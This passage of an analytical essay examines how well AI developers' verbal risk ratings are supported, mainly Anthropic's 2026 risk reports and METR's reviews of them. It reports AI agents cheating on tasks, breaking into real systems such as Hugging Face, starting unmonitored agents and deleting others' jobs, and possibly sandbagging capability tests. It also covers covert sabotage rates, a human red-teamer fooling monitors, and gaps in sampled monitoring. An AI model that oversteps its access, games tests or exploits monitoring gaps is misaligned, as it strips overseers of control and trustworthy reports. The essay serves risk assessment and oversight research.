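The "uncertain" grade affects more than one row, because a clean test result is only reassuring if the model could not have faked it. Suppose that, before any tests, a reader gives a 5% chance that the model has dangerous goals, and that a model without them always passes. If a model with dangerous goals could hide them only 5% of the time, then after a clean result the chance that this one has them is

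0.05 × 0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.26%.

If it could hide them half the time, the chance is

0.05 × 0.5 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 2.6%.

The two figures differ by a factor of ten, even though "very low" could describe either. Neither figure is the chance of a catastrophe, because a model with dangerous goals would still have to get past the company's safeguards.

#### The evidence on hiding

In SHADE-Arena, one of Anthropic's tests, a model must secretly complete a harmful side task while appearing to work only on its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic inferred that a model with a real hidden goal and similar skill would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". The likelihood of being caught depends on how often the model acts. If every failure led to detection, a model that made five independent attempts would escape detection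 only about once in 5,000 times (0.18⁵ ≈ 0.0002), but one that waited for a single good opportunity would escape it almost one time in five.

Anthropic later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true success rate was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors. METR also expected that extra training would raise the model's score.

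Anthropic had checked its detection methods on models that its researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. In one exercise, an automated auditor found the planted behaviour in 7 of 10 cases. One of the three it missed was a model that quietly did poor research, one of the routes to sabotage in the report. A result of 7 in 10 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 35% to 93%. In two other exercises, the methods flagged every misbehaving model, four in one and three in the other. All of these models were weaker than Opus 4.6. METR had already objected in the pilot review that planted behaviours are often broad and easy to trigger, so finding them is weak evidence that the methods would find rare or subtle ones.

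Opus 4.6 had also misbehaved in ways that nobody had planted. While measuring how long a task the model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which it cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although the set-up and the checks for cheating differed. On another set of long programming tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs. Anthropic thought that the problems it had seen came from the model trying, often too eagerly, to finish the assigned task, and did not point to a hidden plan. METR agreed that cheating is not a strong sign of coherent, dangerous goals, but was concerned that Anthropic's assessment had missed some of the misbehaviour and might have missed worse.

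Anthropic also had its own model, Claude Opus 4.5, score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how much it might reward seeking power, and no score exceeded 18. METR learned privately that this scoring had failed on 4% of the environments, though a basic human check found nothing more worrying in those. METR recommended using several different language models for such reviews, since one model may overlook the same thing every time.

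#### Evidence that arrived after release

METR agreed with the overall rating but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new ability. That is legitimate evidence, but its strength depends on how likely a dangerous model would have been to cause a visible incident in those weeks. If that likelihood were 50%, the weeks without an incident would lower the 2.6% chance of dangerous goals given above to about 1.3%, but if it were 5%, they would lower it only to 2.4%.

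Anthropic acknowledged that a model could, in principle, do nothing noticeable for many months to avoid getting caught. It thought current models were very unlikely to adopt that strategy without intermediate failures that would have revealed the danger first.

METR agreed with the rating in March, with evidence that nobody had when Anthropic released the model in February. Its agreement therefore supports the rating as of March more strongly than it supports the judgment Anthropic had to make before release.

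### Four ratings and no probabilities

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covers the company's activities as a whole instead of one model, and rates four dangers:

| Danger | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that upsets the balance of power or speeds up AI itself | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
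| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic gave no numbers for any of these ratings or for its conclusions about automated research and weapons. A reader can guess the order of the ratings, from plain "very low" up to "low", but not how much they differ.

The ratings in the table also have no time period. Anthropic expects to publish a new risk report every three to six months. If "very low" meant a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in each four-month period, the chance over ten years would be about 3%. If it meant 0.1% over the whole decade, the risk would be thirty times smaller.

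Only the rating for new weapons separates the size of the risk from confidence in the estimate. Anthropic explained that it had not yet worked out in detail what kind of AI help would matter most to someone developing such a weapon. A rating of "low" with an admission of doubt is more informative than "low" alone, because readers learn that the rating could change substantially in the next report.

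Anthropic had elsewhere made a prediction that others could check. In 2025, it predicted that highly effective, publicly known *universal jailbreaks* (techniques that get past a model's refusals across a whole subject) would generally be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February 2026, it knew of none in more than six months, so the forecast had held and may have been cautious. Jailbreaks that testers found privately took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped. The forecast covers only one part of the argument about weapons, but if a developer published many like it, others could score its record.

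### A conclusion without enough support

The lowest of the four ratings had the weakest argument behind it. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low" because it thought Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to replace its researchers. The company's automated tests no longer showed this clearly. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one research set. On another set, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 level at which Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher.

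Anthropic's assessment therefore depended heavily on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company reported that none of them thought the model, given better tools, was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report in May and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small, the question was coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, for example, 16 experienced programmers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer when using the tools.

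The yes-or-no question could hide a serious risk. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, they would all have answered no, just as they would have if they had thought the chance was zero. Asking each person for a probability would have separated the two cases.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, which treated a non-response as evidence of safety in a survey meant to detect danger. The error hardly changes the statistics. Even if the staff surveyed had been a random sample, 16 answers without a yes would be compatible with up to 17% of their colleagues saying yes, and 15 answers with up to 18%.

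The way the answers became unanimous was a larger problem. In its earlier review of the sabotage report, which used the same survey, METR pointed out that five of the 16 respondents had originally said yes, three that the replacement was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up, and all five changed their minds. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. If Anthropic questioned only the people who said yes, it could correct a mistaken yes but would leave any mistaken no in place.

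Even a perfect survey on whether Opus 4.6 could replace researchers would not have settled how much it could accelerate their work. METR argued that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it, and that this could also be dangerous. Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry cover models that "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large research teams. The median survey participant thought that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 100%. Such impressions are unreliable, but they illustrate how a model might greatly speed up research without being able to replace researchers.

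In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR said that it would probably have disagreed with the report's rating if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests had since indicated that the model could not automate research in any important field, and no one had publicly reported the model doing so. Anthropic planned to revise the section, but the planned changes, which METR took into account, did not change its judgment of how well the report supported the rating.

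The rating was therefore sharpened when Anthropic published it, although it later looked correct. The sabotage report relied on the same 16 people to limit the model's abilities, so the weakness also affected two of the four ratings.

### Claims about what models can't do

Most developers don't publish overall ratings of this kind. OpenAI's system cards and Google DeepMind's safety reports for new models mainly state whether a model has reached a level of ability the company defines as dangerous. A claim about ability is narrower than a claim about risk, so it should be easier to support, but critics have found gaps in the evidence for these claims too.

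In 2024, Luca Righetti argued that OpenAI's tests of its o1-preview model did not clearly establish the company's claim that the model could not meaningfully help novices make chemical or biological weapons. In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued more broadly that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI often reported strong results on tests of dangerous abilities and then said the model was safe enough, without explaining what result would have changed that conclusion. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has pointed out that tests of written knowledge leave out much of the practical skill that laboratory work requires. These tests can therefore overstate a model's danger as well as understate it.

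One trial in Anthropic's February report shows how the same test can support a claim about one model but not about another. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, and others also used a Claude model without its usual safeguards. Experts graded the plans. Anthropic set its threshold for requiring stronger protections at 2.8 times the internet-only group's average score, which was 25%.

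| Model | Score | Multiple of the internet-only score | Range of the multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 points | 1.7 | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.0 |

The whole range for Sonnet 4 is below 2.8, so the trial is decent evidence that the model had not reached the threshold. The best estimate for Opus 4 is also below 2.8, but its range extends above it. Allowing for error in the 25% figure would widen both ranges. Reporting only that Opus 4 scored below the threshold would therefore overstate the evidence.

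Rather than rely on that comparison, Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger protections because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. A company that acts as if a model has reached a threshold doesn't have to claim confidently that it has or hasn't. This works only while the company has stronger protections ready and is willing to pay for them.

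Critics of high scores also have to explain what the scores mean. Every participant who used Opus 4 made at least one critical mistake, so a score of 63% did not mean that a plan would work. In a harder trial with PhD-level experts, plans written with Opus 4.6 contained 5.6 critical failures on average, and Anthropic needed only 1.8 to rule out the higher level of danger. But the same model beat human experts on several written tests. Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to infer from such results how much a model would help a real attacker over several months. It had set clear thresholds for some tests but admitted that it did not know what score should cause concern on one test of creative biology.

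### METR's own assessment of four companies

A reviewer who follows a developer's argument can miss a danger that the developer never discussed. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead chose the question and wrote the assessment itself, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. The report covers the period from 16 February to 16 March and examines whether AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm there.

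The four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine unpublished evidence about how the companies control their agents. METR (2026) organised its findings by what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its unpublished evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control over the public report. The companies are easier to compare than if each had designed its own report, because one assessor applied the same questions to all four. But they took part voluntarily, so the exercise gives no information about developers that chose not to.

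METR also had one of its researchers work inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's existing monitors with modest effort. Anthropic had reported much better results from its own tests in its February report, where its main monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks, 98% of another 46 and all of another 37. The monitor also caught all five real work sessions that staff had edited to include an attack, but Anthropic noted that nobody had repeatedly adjusted those attacks to get past it. Success against fixed examples is weak evidence that a monitor would catch an opponent who can study it and try again.

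The exercise still gave some support to the low rating. METR judged that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models do much of their planning in text that monitors can read, so METR concluded that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for them. In the pilot review, METR had questioned the assumption that models plan in readable text, because it worried that a model might make simple decisions without writing anything down. The assumption is more plausible here because working out how to defeat a monitoring system takes many steps.

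### What a reviewer's agreement is worth

Outside reviewers can check whether a report's argument supports its conclusion, but they can't check whether a rating like "very low but not negligible" is calibrated, because it has no number to score. METR and Anthropic both used that phrase for the risk from Opus 4.6, and they may have had different numbers in mind.

METR agreed with the main conclusion each time it reviewed one of these three reports. How reassuring that is depends on how often METR would also agree with a rating that was too low. Suppose it would accept 95% of correct ratings. If it would also accept 20% of wrong ones, its agreement is almost five times as likely when a rating is correct as when it is wrong. If it would accept 60% of wrong ones, its agreement is only 1.6 times as likely. Nobody knows the real figures. METR's verdict on the automated-research section shows that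 it is willing to reject an argument, but no rating it reviewed has yet proved wrong, so its willingness to reject a wrong rating is untested.

The most useful findings depended on access to unpublished material. The public versions of the reports left out both the early assurance about training pressure and the problems with SHADE-Arena. For the pilot, METR saw the full text, Anthropic's internal review and written answers to a list of questions on topics such as hidden abilities and misleading test results. It had asked OpenAI similar questions when it evaluated GPT-5. But METR had to take much of Anthropic's information on trust. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the model, and by the time it published the review it had been able to interview only one employee to check the company's answers.

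As conditions of access, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic checked both sabotage reviews before publication. The check led to no changes in the pilot review and one in the Opus 4.6 review, where METR reworded a minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of the Opus 4.6 review. A veto right makes favourable reviews less convincing even if the company never uses it, because readers can't know whether they would have seen an unfavourable one. METR reduced this problem by getting permission to say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. In future, METR wants companies to be able to remove only confidential details.

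The choice of reviewer matters for a similar reason. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR both endorsed the pilot rating, but the second endorsement adds much less than the first if both rely on the same view of what current models can do. Reviewers could grade the same evidence more harshly or more kindly depending on how likely they thought hidden goals were from the start. Two outside organisations could each grade the same risk report before seeing the other's grades, in line with the test that Graydon and Holloway suggest. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an outside review of the August 2026 report, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that it had not done so.

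## Incidents of 2026 and the ratings revised after them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within a month, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed incidents involving Claude models. None was a catastrophe, but readers can compare them with what the developers had already published about their models.

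### What developers had claimed beforehand

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, during a test of OpenAI agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

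OpenAI had not published an overall rating of the risk from its own agents before the attack, so nobody can show that it was overconfident. However, this also left its readers with less information about that risk.

Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for much longer. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, first disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests with their safeguards against hacking deliberately switched off, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the faulty tests back to April. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that models had unintended internet access 141,006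 times, and that Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests.

By then, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its Claude Mythos Preview model as very low, but higher than for previous models. It published that rating in April, kept it for Claude Opus 4.8 in May, and in June rated the risk from Claude Mythos 5 as very low. These ratings cover disasters such as the sabotage of safety research, so three break-ins during tests don't contradict them. But the break-ins weaken an assumption supporting the ratings, that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. They happened in another company's test environment, where Anthropic's usual monitoring may not have applied, but a model trying to avoid detection would also be more likely to succeed in such an environment.

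Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including one, so developers could easily have missed this behaviour in an ordinary set of alignment tests. The rate may be far higher among runs that gave a model some reason to attack a real system, because many of the 141,006 runs probably gave it none.

AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, also with its hacking safeguards deliberately switched off. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), counts 19 actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Without knowing how many runs each model had, readers can't tell which was more prone to misbehave. The "very low" rating for Mythos 5 still stands after this incident, for the same reason as before. But AISI had given the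 model internet access on purpose, so a faulty test environment can't explain the behaviour, which makes it better evidence about the model itself.

Anthropic argued in February that the misbehaviour it saw in Claude Opus 4.6 came from trying too eagerly to finish assigned tasks. The new incidents are compatible with that explanation, since the models were working on hacking tests, but much is still unclear. On 31 August, Anthropic was still analysing its own incidents and AISI's, and Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked the company in a follow-up letter what it still did not know about each one.

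### How the August report divides up the risk

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. Its misalignment section considers eight routes to catastrophe. Models could hold back effort on safety research or deliberately undermine it, help future misaligned models by tampering with code or training data, escape the company's control inside or outside its systems, or undermine other AI developers or governments.

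Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a model's computation. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, or contrary to the company's written principles for the model, and if it could affect the output. This includes scheming that leaves no visible trace, but not honest mistakes. Anthropic then distinguishes three kinds:

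- *Known* misalignment is any form that Anthropic has reason to think exists.
- *Unknown pervasive* misalignment would appear across a wide range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it.
- *Unknown context-dependent* misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

For each kind, the expected harm is a product of three factors:

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of that harm nobody prevents

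The total risk from these routes is the sum of the three products. Anthropic describes the factors in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm | Would the company prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Likely |

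The equation is true by definition, as Mowshowitz points out, so all the evidence has to come from the estimates of the factors. Because known misalignment certainly exists, its low rating depends entirely on limited harm and successful prevention. The low rating for pervasive misalignment depends mostly on such misalignment being very unlikely, because Anthropic is much less sure that it could prevent the harm.

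Two more claims cover what the equation leaves out. One is that the list of eight routes is sufficient. The other is that there is little risk of somebody deliberately misaligning a model, because this would be hard to do unnoticed and few people would have a motive.

### One assumption behind several factors

Many of these ratings depend on another of Anthropic's claims, that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the checks the company uses to judge and control them. If models can't hide misbehaviour, a lack of evidence for it suggests that it is rare, and monitors will probably catch whatever does occur. Neither conclusion holds if models can hide it, and Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of its other claims would then fail too.

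This makes it dangerous to estimate each factor separately. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities, and gives these invented probabilities for pervasive misalignment:

| | Without strong covert capabilities | With them | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misalignment exists unnoticed | 0.1% | 10% | 1.09% |
| It would cause a catastrophe if nobody intervened | 10% | 50% | 14% |
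| Nobody intervenes in time | 20% | 90% | 27% |
| All three | 0.002% | 4.5% | |

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.0109 × 0.14 × 0.27 ≈ 0.04%. The correct calculation works out the risk in each case first and then combines the two:

0.9 × 0.002% + 0.1 × 4.5% ≈ 0.45%

The true figure is 11 times higher because the three factors are bad in the same cases. More than 99% of it comes from the possibility that the model has strong covert capabilities. Halving that probability would halve the risk, while eliminating the risk when the model lacks those capabilities would hardly change the total. Anthropic gives no numbers for these factors, so readers can't tell whether it allowed for the dependence between them.

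Anthropic's evidence that covert capabilities are weak comes from tests in which models do poorly at disguising their actions, choosing when to misbehave, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and reasoning without writing it down. Mowshowitz thinks the conclusion is probably right for now but objects to the evidence, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise such tests and do badly on purpose.

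Anthropic also disclosed that some of its systems for calculating rewards had accidentally been able to read the models' written reasoning during training. It estimates that this affected 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. These are lower bounds, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic believes that the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, although it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

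The company had believed that it had removed nearly all such leaks, and then found more. During METR's review of the pilot report on Opus 4, the company also had to withdraw an assurance that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. Having been wrong about this more than once, it should be less confident the next time.

#### Whether monitors would catch a model in time

Anthropic's argument about prevention also combines several steps: for most kinds of harm, a misaligned model would have to try more than once, some of its attempts would happen in monitored activity, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then fix the problem. If monitors read a quarter of the relevant activity and recognise half of the misbehaviour in it, they would catch one attempt in eight. A model that made 20 independent attempts would then go undetected only about 7% of the time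 (0.875²⁰ ≈ 0.07). But if all 20 attempts happened in unmonitored activity, the monitors would catch none of them.

Anthropic's monitoring has gaps. One of its main monitors reviews a 25% sample of potentially consequential actions by its internal coding agents, and other activity gets much less attention or none. Anthropic admits that a model with enough knowledge of its situation could, in principle, predict some of the gaps. In one incident in the report, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other unmonitored agents, and staff noticed only because it deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident.

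These failures show a weakness in judging the risk by models' covert capabilities. Neither these agents nor the models that broke into real systems needed to be good at hiding, because nobody was watching. Anthropic could be right that its models are bad at evading its checks and still overestimate how much those checks would catch.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the reason as "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it raised the rating because it had become less certain of them. It also wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made it less confident that severe misalignment would appear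 only in models deliberately trained for it. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's incident.

This is the kind of correction for model uncertainty that Ord and his co-authors recommend. Mowshowitz thinks it was needed, but he doubts that the arguments supported "very low" in the first place. Anthropic rated the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts. Anthropic might have used "low" more loosely for that claim than for the overall rating, but readers can't check this without numbers.

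#### A gap that lasted eleven months

The clearest error concerned chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The error also stopped the company from recording flagged conversations for review.

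Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search what the contractors had written. Of the 1,197 transcripts it marked as high risk, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the flagged transcripts, but it doesn't show how many harmful ones the model missed. Reading a random sample of the others would help only a little. Even if all 1,000 exchanges in a sample were harmless, the rule of three shows that this would be compatible with up to 0.3% being harmful overall, or about 400,000 out of 133 million.

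The gap was still open in February, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Anthropic now says it overlooked the contractor platforms in that report and should have rated the risk "low". It also warns that finding this gap makes it more likely that similar ones exist. The Next Web describes another failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which they could access without its biological filters for about two weeks.

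The rating was wrong even though nobody is known to have been harmed. February's assessment covered the dangers it listed but gave too little weight to any it might have missed, the same fault as in the car repair lists in the 1978 experiment.

#### New thresholds and a few numbers

For new chemical and biological weapons, ratings from before and after May are harder to compare because Anthropic (2026) changed its policy that month "to better track the threat model of concern". The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, while the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the August report concedes that Anthropic's models may give significant help but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the real danger better. But if a company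 changes a threshold when its models may be about to cross it, a finding that they haven't crossed the new threshold doesn't show whether they crossed the old one.

Anthropic published some probabilities for these weapons, which it had not done in February. Mowshowitz reports that it gave each potential attacker a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop something much worse than Covid-19, and each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success. If an attempt succeeded, the chance of the weapon being used, including by accident, would be 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these estimates for one attacker gives a range from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500.

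Anthropic's overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade is the risk that ten independent attackers would produce. The highest figure is 400 times the lowest, so the range openly reflects the uncertainty, but critics can now dispute each part of it. Mowshowitz objects that large states would attempt such weapons more often if they expected to succeed, and that accidental releases are more likely than the range allows.

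#### Automated research

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low" in February and "low" in August. METR would probably have disagreed with the February rating based on that report's evidence alone. Some commentators treat the August rating as unchanged, so Anthropic may have raised it between the two reports.

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before because its most concrete tests no longer show improvements.

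Anthropic partly replaced these tests with CoBench, which tests whether models can find the root causes of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully substitute for its research staff. Stating that score improves on February's survey of 16 employees, because readers know in advance what result would change the conclusion. However, the benchmark still doesn't cover cases where AI greatly speeds up research without replacing anyone. Anthropic believes AI has made its research significantly faster but has not yet doubled the pace of progress, which is the threshold in its policy.

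### The same rating in one document after another

Anthropic repeated "very low" in several documents before changing it:

| Date in 2026 | Newest model assessed | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Unchanged from Mythos Preview |
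| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| 14 August | Model 2 | Low |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |

Some of these seven judgments rely on earlier ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, Anthropic kept the existing rating because it reasoned that the model was no more advanced than the company's most capable one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 similarly compared that model with Claude Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating a long assessment, but an error in the first rating carries over to every model that inherits it.

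Anthropic's risk rating rose between the July and September system cards because the company had learned more, not because its models had suddenly become more dangerous. The July card rated the risk "very low". Anthropic published it on 24 July, after the Hugging Face attack became public but six days before disclosing its own incidents. The August report rated the risk "low", even though it covered the company's models only up to 15 July. In September, Anthropic assessed the risk as "low rather than very low" and gave the same explanation as in August. The incidents involved earlier models, but the same doubts about testing and monitoring applied to the new ones.

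A correction to the Mythos 5 system card shows how little verbal risk ratings convey without numbers. Anthropic (2026) had described the risk as "low" in the card's summary and "very low" in its main text, and corrected the summary on 25 June. If the ratings had been 1% and 0.1%, the tenfold difference would have been obvious. Because they were only words, the company could confuse them in June and then, in August, report a change from one to the other as a finding.

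### What a near-miss does to a low estimate

Bayes' rule shows how much an incident should change a low estimate. In the earlier example, a reader is 95% confident in an argument for a risk of 1 in 10,000 and would otherwise put the risk at 1%, which gives a combined estimate of about 6 in 10,000. Suppose these are yearly risks, and the argument holds if the developer's safeguards are sound and fails if they are weak.

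Then an incident occurs. If it would happen in 5% of years with sound safeguards and 50% of years with weak ones, the probability that the safeguards are weak rises from 5% to

0.05 × 0.50 ÷ (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 34%.

The estimated risk is now

0.66 × 0.0001 + 0.34 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0035,

or 35 in 10,000, about six times higher than before. If incidents are common even with sound safeguards, the same event means much less:

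| Chance of an incident with sound safeguards | With weak safeguards | Risk after an incident | Risk after a year without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 35 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 40% | 50% | 7 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |

The break-ins probably belong nearer the second row. Evaluators had switched off the models' protections against hacking and given the models hacking tests, so some accidents were likely even if the safeguards for ordinary use were sound. The delay in noticing the break-ins is stronger evidence, because weak monitoring is much more likely than sound monitoring to miss a break-in for weeks or months. That would make the time Anthropic took to find its three incidents more worrying than the incidents themselves.

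The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI should not count as three independent pieces of evidence either. All three involved hacking tests with advanced models, and Anthropic found its cases because it searched for them after OpenAI's. If each incident were ten times as likely with weak safeguards as with strong ones, treating the three as independent would multiply the odds that safeguards are weak by a thousand, but if they all had one cause, the odds would rise only tenfold.

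An incident can justify a higher estimate without showing that the earlier one was miscalibrated. In the first example, the reader put the chance of an incident at about 7% a year, so even if that estimate was well calibrated, an incident would occur about once every 14 years. If a developer had published a 1% chance that one of its models would break into a real system during the year, a break-in would favour a rival forecast of 50% by 50 to 1. That comparison is impossible with "very low", because the rating has no number and refers to a catastrophe rather than a break-in.

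The last column of the table assumes that next year's models will be about as dangerous as this year's. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that they will be more dangerous, because capabilities are improving faster than safety techniques.

### Whether the downgrade was good calibration

Anthropic publicly changed its rating when new evidence arrived, as good calibration requires, although it could have kept a more flattering one. It also published Claude Mythos 5's unfavourable review of the draft. Claude, which had access to internal messages and documents, called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It pointed out that a system for keeping certain material out of training data had repeatedly failed.

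Claude also reported that senior staff had argued for and against raising the rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but did not address them in more detail before publication. Claude may share blind spots with the models it was assessing, so its praise is weak evidence, but the specific criticisms that Anthropic accepted are more useful.

Mowshowitz also welcomes the disclosures and found the report moderately reassuring overall, but he thinks its central arguments are weaker than they should be. Since these are presumably the best arguments available, reading them modestly lowered his confidence that the risk is low, and he leans towards calling it "medium". He agrees that a near-term catastrophe is unlikely.

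Mowshowitz's best objection is that Anthropic knew the list of eight routes when it designed its defences, so they may work much less well against a danger that nobody listed. Researchers keep some examples out of a model's training for the same reason, so that they can test it on examples it hasn't seen. Anthropic's threat model also focuses on intentional harm, whereas Mowshowitz sees most of the damage at OpenAI, including damage to its training process, as incidental to what the agents were trying to do. The contractor platforms are a second example of a danger missing from a list, though in a different part of the report.

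He also doubts Anthropic's claim that it would be somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment existed, the company would have missed it throughout training and testing, which would be a reason to trust its other defences less. Anthropic would presumably reply that "somewhat likely" is a weak claim and that the main protection is the low probability of such misalignment, but that protection also depends on the company's ability to notice misalignment.

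If readers can predict which way a company's ratings will move, that also suggests poor calibration, because a predictable rise should already be in the estimate. Both August revisions, the one to the misalignment rating and the correction to February's rating for known weapons, were upward. Two rises are too few to establish a pattern, and April's increase doesn't count because it followed the arrival of a more capable model.

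A scale with only a few words on it also hides small decreases. A company that became slightly less worried after every quiet month and much more worried after an incident might be perfectly calibrated, but its published ratings would seem only to rise.

The evidence of overconfidence is therefore stronger for the biological rating than for the misalignment rating. Anthropic has said that February's "very low" was too low given its safeguards at the time, and the error came from a part of its operations that it had not examined. For misalignment, the company found new reasons for doubt, but nothing in 2026 shows whether the right rating in July was "very low", "low" or "medium".

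## Reporting rules that could reduce overconfidence

One rule could require developers to tie each rating word to a range of numbers. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts already write under rules like this. If Anthropic had followed one, someone might have noticed sooner that it had confused "low" with "very low" in June 2026, and readers would have known how large the change in August was. Other possible rules concern what a risk report contains, who checks it and whether anyone scores its predictions.

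### Tying words to numbers

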